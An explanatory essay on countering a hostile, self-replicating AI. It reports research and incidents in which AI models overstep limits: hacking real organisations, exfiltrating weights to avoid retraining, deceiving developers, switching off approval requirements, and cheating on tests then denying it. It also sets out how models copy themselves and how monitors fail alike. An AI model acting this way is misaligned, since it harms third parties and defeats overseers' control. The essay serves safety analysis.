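If defences fail, a hostile AI may already be running on other people's machines. Suppose there are 1,000 copies. Some are in data centres whose owners want to help, some are on computers whose owners haven't noticed them, and some are in countries whose governments won't cooperate. If the defender deletes 99% of the copies in one sweep, ten remain. If those double every hour, there will be 1,000 again in less than seven hours.

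No AI is publicly known to have spread like this. The danger depends partly on whether models can copy themselves and keep the copies running.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

To spread without help, a model has to gain access to computers, copy its weights onto them, start the copy and keep it running. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests these abilities separately, with 86 tasks. The five frontier models in the original study could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

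AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 groups of tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at keeping copies running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

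Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. They told each model to break into a server, install an AI there and get it answering questions. The success rates leave out attempts in which the model refused:

| Model | Refused | Produced a working copy |
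|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 19% | 33% |

Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4. However, the Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because they run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights. To escape, they would also have to steal those weights and probably find much more hardware.

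The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody helped after the first instruction.

The servers were very easy targets, though. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agents where to find them. A real attacker would have to find vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle now. Finding them may get easier, because Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card. Developers have also released better hacking models than Opus 4.6 since the experiment.

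Evidence about whether models would try to copy themselves is harder to interpret. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents had routine jobs in a realistic computing cluster, such as keeping a service running under heavy load. According to Air and colleagues, over half the models tried to copy themselves. But starting more copies is a normal way to handle heavy load, so they may not have been trying to escape. Air and colleagues also cite a more worrying experiment, in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

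A person who wants an AI to spread can tell it to. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both used to treat self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, but no longer do. Success rates at self-replication have risen fast, so it would be sensible to keep watching this ability closely.

### Sending another AI after it

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. Two of his options use AI.

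One option is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines as the hostile AI and use up the computing power. They would have to be good at hacking and able to change themselves fast enough to survive the hostile AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch. Vermeer considers the switch optional, because stopping the hostile AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the hostile AI might find the switch and use it. But without a switch, people could be unable to control either the vermin or the hostile AI.

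Even successful vermin might only delay a hostile AI. If they took 90% of a machine's computing power, the AI would run at about a tenth of its normal speed, but so would the owner's software. On a hospital's computers, this slowdown could do as much harm as the hostile AI.

The other option is a "hunter/killer AI", which would search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. It too needs strong hacking abilities, and it has to beat an adaptable opponent while staying aligned or under human control. Vermeer suspects that it can't do both, because it might lose if it has less independence than its opponent and might escape control itself if it has as much. He calls both options "tool AI", but that label seems wrong for a program that breaks into computers around the world and adapts to an enemy, so people shouldn't expect it to be as safe as an AI that only gives advice.

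However, the hunter might have far more computing power. A hostile AI has to steal its computing power, often while fighting the owners' defences, whereas governments and companies could give the hunter entire data centres. The extra computing power could make up for the capability the hunter loses to its safety restrictions but, as Vermeer notes, only if more computation makes it more capable.

Both kinds of program also have to break into machines that the hostile AI controls. Vermeer acknowledges that this may be impossible for the vermin if the hostile AI has secured those machines. A machine's owner can still physically unplug it.

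### Cutting the internet or the power

Vermeer's other options don't use AI. An internet shutdown could stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. The most practical target might be the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. With those servers off, most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the companies that carry most long-distance traffic would do more, but many are outside the United States. Physically cutting every connection isn't feasible, because there are over 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links.

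Shutting down the internet would contain the hostile AI without deleting it, and people would have to organise the clean-up offline. A shutdown could also prevent an AI sent to remove the hostile one from reaching its targets. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first and shutting down the internet afterwards, which would partly avoid this problem.

His last resort is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The buildings that house large computers might protect them, but the pulse could destroy the power grid that people need. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

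Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. He concludes that governments should plan together for such a crisis and, above all, prevent it. His paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, because he was looking for options with global reach. But local measures give a defender its clearest advantage, provided it knows which machines to switch off.

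### Why identifying the attacker came first

RAND also asked people to work through a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen of them were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

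In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants had to decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

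Participants wanted to identify the attacker first because the best response depended on who it was. If China was responsible, they thought the attack would be an act of war and the United States should prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a hostile AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Mobilising against China while working closely with it would be very hard. A hostile AI could exploit this by planting evidence that blamed a rival country.

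They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have broken into. For the second half, they wanted a way to counterattack, communications the AI couldn't compromise, backups for essential services and a private channel to China. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far. These discussions show what experienced people would want in a crisis, but not whether any of it would work.

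### From detection to recovery

A defensive AI could help at every stage of a response, and it wouldn't always have to match the hostile one.

A weaker AI could do well at detection. Air and colleagues list several signs of an AI copying itself, including large file transfers, unusual use of chips and scanning of the network. One of their Qwen models took up about 119 gigabytes, and monitoring software can detect a transfer of that size without understanding the model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team spotted unusual data leaving its research systems in July 2026. Agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

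But companies that work with AI routinely make large data transfers, so a defender has to tell the hostile ones from the ordinary ones. A defensive AI could do much of that sorting, but it would have more trouble with a copy that is stored on a disk and not running, because such a copy produces none of these signs.

An AI trying to work out who is responsible can compare records from many networks much faster than people can. GLM-5.2 did similar work for Hugging Face after the July break-in. But the most useful records may belong to somebody else. For example, it was OpenAI that traced that attack to its own agents. Smith and colleagues note that the US government would also depend on information from the owners of affected networks. Agreements to share records could therefore help more than a cleverer AI.

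Lawful control helps most in isolating infected machines. An owner can cancel passwords, block network traffic or cut the power without outsmarting the AI. A person in charge can also refuse to let it in. In the most serious case in AISI's July test, an agent created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The attempt failed because a human reviewer recognised the code and refused it, Khaleej Times reported in *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026).

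Isolation has to be faster than the spread. Suppose each copy tries to spread once an hour, succeeds with probability *s*, and runs for *T* hours before somebody disconnects it. On average it produces

*s* × *T*

new copies, so the total shrinks if this number is below 1. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At that speed, the total shrinks only if fewer than about 0.4% of attempts succeed. If automated monitoring cut the time to under three hours, the total would shrink even at the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved on easy targets. The defender therefore doesn't have to delete every copy at once, as long as it keeps disconnecting them faster than they spread. Patching helps too, because it lowers *s*.

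Some machines are dangerous to disconnect. Participants in the RAND exercises didn't know which systems the government could shut down, or what else would fail if it did. A defensive AI could help map these dependencies before a crisis. If the hostile AI has taken over the software that controls a machine, someone may need to turn it off with a physical switch. Some participants wanted manufacturers to build in such switches.

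Complete removal is much harder. Owners can erase their own machines but have no authority over machines in an uncooperative country. A hunter AI might be able to break into those machines, if the law allowed it. Large models are harder to hide, because running them may take specialised hardware that is mostly in big data centres. Small models can hide in more places but are usually less capable. If the hostile AI is an open-weight model, erasing every stolen copy isn't enough, because anyone can download it and start again. In some of Palisade's tests, the agents themselves downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine.

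Restoring a machine requires less skill, because the hostile AI can't interfere with a computer that has been disconnected and erased. A defensive AI could reinstall software, check it for changes and help decide which services to bring back first. But it needs a backup from before the break-in. If a company takes ten days to notice an intruder and keeps backups for only a week, all of its backups could contain the hostile AI.

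## Could the defending AI be trusted, and would it be allowed to act?

An AI that could find and delete a hostile AI on machines around the world could also take over those machines. The same is true of any defender strong enough to stop every attack. If such a defender is misaligned, or the wrong people control it, its builders have created the danger they wanted to prevent. They therefore have good reason to restrict it, but restricting it also helps the attacker.

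Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose a hostile AI has a 20% chance of taking over if there is no defender, 12% if there is a tightly restricted one, and 5% if there is one that can act freely. The restricted defender has a 1% chance of taking over itself, so the total risk with it is about 13%. If the free defender's own chance is *m*, the total risk is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × 5%

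This is below 13% only if *m* is less than about 8%. Nobody knows how to measure *m* for an AI that strong.

Today's models have some of the necessary abilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that they could beat an alert security team. But a company would learn a lot by having such a model test its defences, provided the model attacked only that company.

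### When models attacked the wrong systems

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters that Anthropic adds to released models.

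The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got further into the systems of a security company. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
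- An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and in July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation now looks less secure. A later Anthropic assessment covers a fourth incident and, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, contradicts the July account. But the assessment also offers some reassurance, because a much larger search of past transcripts found no other cases as serious.

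Even Anthropic's original explanation would make a defending AI harder to trust. An AI that fights intruders will constantly come across unfamiliar machines and have to decide which it may attack. If it can wrongly persuade itself that a stranger's computer is a legitimate target, it can do a lot of harm without any hidden goal. The newest model was the one that stopped, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

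In AISI's July incident, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic gave to vetted defenders. The other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

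The same article describes AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, again with the cyber filters off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed out-of-scope attacks.

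OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This result and the finding that Astra completed more attacks in a hacking exercise could both be right, because a model can be more careful in everyday programming and less careful when hacking. Astra may also have completed more attacks partly because it is more capable.

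A defender would need to misbehave much less often than either result suggests. If it did a million tasks a day and misbehaved as often as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, it would produce about 630 of these flags daily. In one flagged case, Astra had switched off the requirement to approve each action, one of the main restrictions people would want on a defender.

In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it protects people only if someone is there to refuse. A company facing hundreds of alerts at night would be tempted to automate its replies too.

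AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra might break rules more readily when it thinks nothing real is at stake, or follow them more carefully when it thinks someone is testing it. This makes it hard to establish that any defender is safe. If a defender passed all of 1,000 independent tests, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.3%, but only in situations like the tests, and a real opportunity to take over could be very different.

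### Would the AIs side with each other?

One response is to have several AIs watch one another. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once the AIs are advanced enough. He thinks 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because each could understand the others' code well enough to predict whether they would keep a bargain. People couldn't do this, so they couldn't take part in such bargains. A defending AI might then agree to share the world with the hostile AI instead of fighting it.

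Yudkowsky's argument applies to defenders whose goals conflict with people's. A defender that really wants what its operators want has no reason to accept such a bargain. The argument is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on AIs of doubtful loyalty to control one another.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argues that developers can readily avoid collusion, even among AIs that may not be trustworthy, by using varied systems with separate tasks. For example, one system could write a software patch and another, with different training, could look for faults in it without knowing which system wrote it. The two would have little opportunity to make a deal, and the second would do its job best by exposing any faults in the patch.

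Variety among the AIs matters because a conspiracy fails if a single member reports it. Suppose ten AIs check a piece of work and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting a plot. The chance that none reports it is about one in 1,000. But if they are ten copies of one model and all make the same choice, the chance is 50%.

Drexler's argument seems convincing for work that developers can divide into short, separate tasks, such as checking code. It is weaker for defending a network over several months. The AI that detects an intruder has to alert the one that isolates machines, and both need to remember earlier events. Limiting their communication and memory would make collusion harder but would also make them worse at defending the network.

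There is little direct evidence about which of them is right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together on something they weren't supposed to do, but they were all trying to complete the same test, so their cooperation doesn't show that AIs with conflicting goals would unite against people. Today's models also can't inspect one another's code in the way Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Defenders that fail alike

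AI monitors can all miss the same attack without conspiring. Suppose a company has four monitors and each misses 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four miss only 0.16% of attacks. But if a quarter of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they all share, all four miss about 5%. Adding more monitors with the same weakness would hardly reduce that figure, and a hostile AI would look for attacks that exploit the weakness.

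Models from different developers misbehave in similar ways. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in at least some hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned models afterwards, the models often didn't admit it. The tendency is therefore widespread, but these results don't show whether different models fail on the same occasions, which matters more for defence.

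Anthropic's incidents come closer to showing a shared cause, because the same false statement, that there was no internet access, misled three models, though all were versions of Claude. Anthropic also used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for further incidents. That is probably the only practical way to read so many, but Claude could overlook misbehaviour that it doesn't recognise as wrong. noze's article also describes a monitor that accepted the misbehaving model's reasoning.

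Using models from several developers should help, although Abram Demski's objection still applies, because the models may have similar weaknesses if companies train them in similar ways on similar data. A different model can be worth adding even if it is less capable. Suppose the best available monitor misses 5% of attacks. Adding a second copy that makes the same mistakes wouldn't help, but adding a weaker model that misses 15% would leave only 0.75% missed by both, if their mistakes are unrelated. A company could therefore get a lot of protection from a safe model with a fairly large alignment tax, provided it was built differently.

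### What the law would allow

Even a trustworthy defender might lack permission to act. A defensive AI has to obey the law because its operators do, and Barten and Martin suggest five legal forms it could take, based on the organisations that fight human attackers:

| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems from a clear attacker | Few powers outside those systems |
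| Police | Act against an AI that is breaking the law | Has to wait for a crime, and can act only in its own country |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Can't usually act against its own citizens, and could start a war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Could cause a conflict if another country finds out |
| Sovereign | Do anything the constitution allows while performing the functions of a state | Might need its own democratic mandate |

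Suppose a hostile AI attacks a hospital from a rented server in another country. A security company could block the traffic and repair the hospital's machines, but it generally couldn't break into the server. The police would have to ask the police in that country for help. An army or security service might be able to disable the server, but the other country might see that as an attack. By then, the AI could have moved somewhere else.

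The server would be much easier to deal with if its owner agreed. An owner who has lost control of an AI will often want it gone. But Barten and Martin point out that some owners may not believe their AI is dangerous, and others may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better. In those cases, perhaps only the police could act, and only once the AI had broken a law. If an AI gained control entirely by legal means, such as persuading people to hand over power, the police might never have grounds to stop it.

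A defending AI could ignore the law, but Barten and Martin expect a stronger public backlash the more powerful the AI is. In the extreme case, the backlash could be so severe that the AI would have to take over the world itself to keep operating even slightly outside the law. Governments could pass laws giving defensive AIs wider powers, but those powers could threaten people's freedom, and the laws might be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger from hostile AIs.

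These limits vary by country, and Barten and Martin offer a rough classification rather than a legal analysis. Finding flaws, detecting intruders and restoring machines would probably face the fewest legal limits, since owners can authorise all of this on their own systems. A hunter/killer AI would face the most, because it has to enter other people's systems without permission. The 2026 incidents give governments another reason to be cautious about allowing that.

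### Acting before the attack

In Yudkowsky's pivotal act, the first powerful aligned AI would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one instead of waiting for an attack. This is the most ambitious job proposed for a defensive AI, and it makes the trust dilemma most severe because the AI would have to overpower projects belonging to companies and governments that had not attacked anyone.

Seth Herd has argued that the world could be in great danger without such an act, even if researchers solve alignment. He expects the first powerful AIs to follow their owners' orders. If progress is fairly gradual, these AIs would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones, because they would have no miraculous weapon that could destroy the world's AI chips. Their owners might reasonably refuse to try this, since it could fail or lead to nuclear war.

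More and more people would then own AIs that can improve themselves. Herd thinks one owner would eventually tell an AI to hide, become more powerful and take over. He expects whoever attacks first to win, because causing destruction by surprise is easier than preventing it. He compares the situation to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although everyone would be better off if nobody did.

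In this argument, the risk depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the yearly chance that at least one will is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with 100. Herd compares this to nuclear weapons, since the world has survived so far with nine nuclear powers. He thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of owners, but not indefinitely.

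One of Herd's readers pointed out that if striking first works so well, the first owner should be able to carry out a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, a later attacker shouldn't be able to take over so easily either. A partial answer is that a ruthless attacker can accept millions of deaths, while a responsible owner can't. But that answer holds only if attack is much easier than defence, which is uncertain in most of the areas that matter. Herd's conclusion is plausible for an attack with biological weapons, but far less so for one that needs new factories.

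Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to planning a pivotal act at all. If a company intends to shut down its rivals by force, the rivals have good reason to fear it. They may race to finish their own AI first, refuse to share safety research, or try to stop the company before its AI is ready. Critch would rather spread the work of preventing dangerous AI among many institutions. For example, a company could show governments convincing evidence that a kind of AI is dangerous and let them restrict it by law.

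The race model described earlier supports his concern. In that model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and a plan to disable every competitor seems likely to increase enmity. The plan could therefore make an unsafe AI more likely even if nobody carries it out.

Yudkowsky would answer that governments won't act in time, and his pessimism about their speed is reasonable. Bengio says that laws and treaties take years, if not decades, to put in place. But he still thinks treaties are worth pursuing, and suggests making them easier to enforce through the advanced chips that AI training needs. Few companies can make these chips, and governments could require that the chips run only code approved by a jointly chosen authority. This would do part of what a pivotal act is meant to do without giving one AI power over everyone. It would fail if training came to need so little computing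 power that ordinary chips were enough, or if someone stole a finished model that could run on ordinary chips.

Herd also seems to prefer an agreement to a surprise attack. He hopes the first governments to see a superhuman AI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to persuade other countries to join, and use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, he says a benevolent takeover and preventing the spread of such AI are probably the only approaches that could work in the long term.

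### Who controls the defender?

Any of these plans could leave one company or government in control of an AI that nobody else can resist. Alignment doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants will also help its owner seize power. A president could tell it to treat political opponents as security threats. A company could have it sabotage competitors and claim that this prevents an AI takeover.

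Bengio therefore argues that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse such power. He writes that even if people knew how to control a superintelligent AI, they would still lack the institutions to prevent such abuse. He suggests requiring AI companies to have independent scientists and representatives of the public on their boards, and giving trusted outside researchers controlled access to the companies' code. He also wants democratic governments, rather than chief executives, to decide when a model is too dangerous to release openly.

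Shared control could slow the defender down, but it doesn't have to. Suppose five independent people hold keys to the defender's most dangerous powers. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abuse of those powers and an 80% chance of responding in time to a real emergency:

| Approvals needed | Chance of allowing an abuse | Chance of acting in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the only key | 10% | 80% |
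| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of the five keys is safer than trusting one person, and more reliable because two people can be asleep or unreachable without stopping the defence. Requiring all five would make abuse extremely unlikely but would usually leave the defender unable to act. Sharing the keys helps only if the holders are independent. If a president can dismiss all five, the president effectively controls every key. The arrangement also fails if the AI can act without the keys, so someone has to check that it can't switch off the approval step as Astra did.
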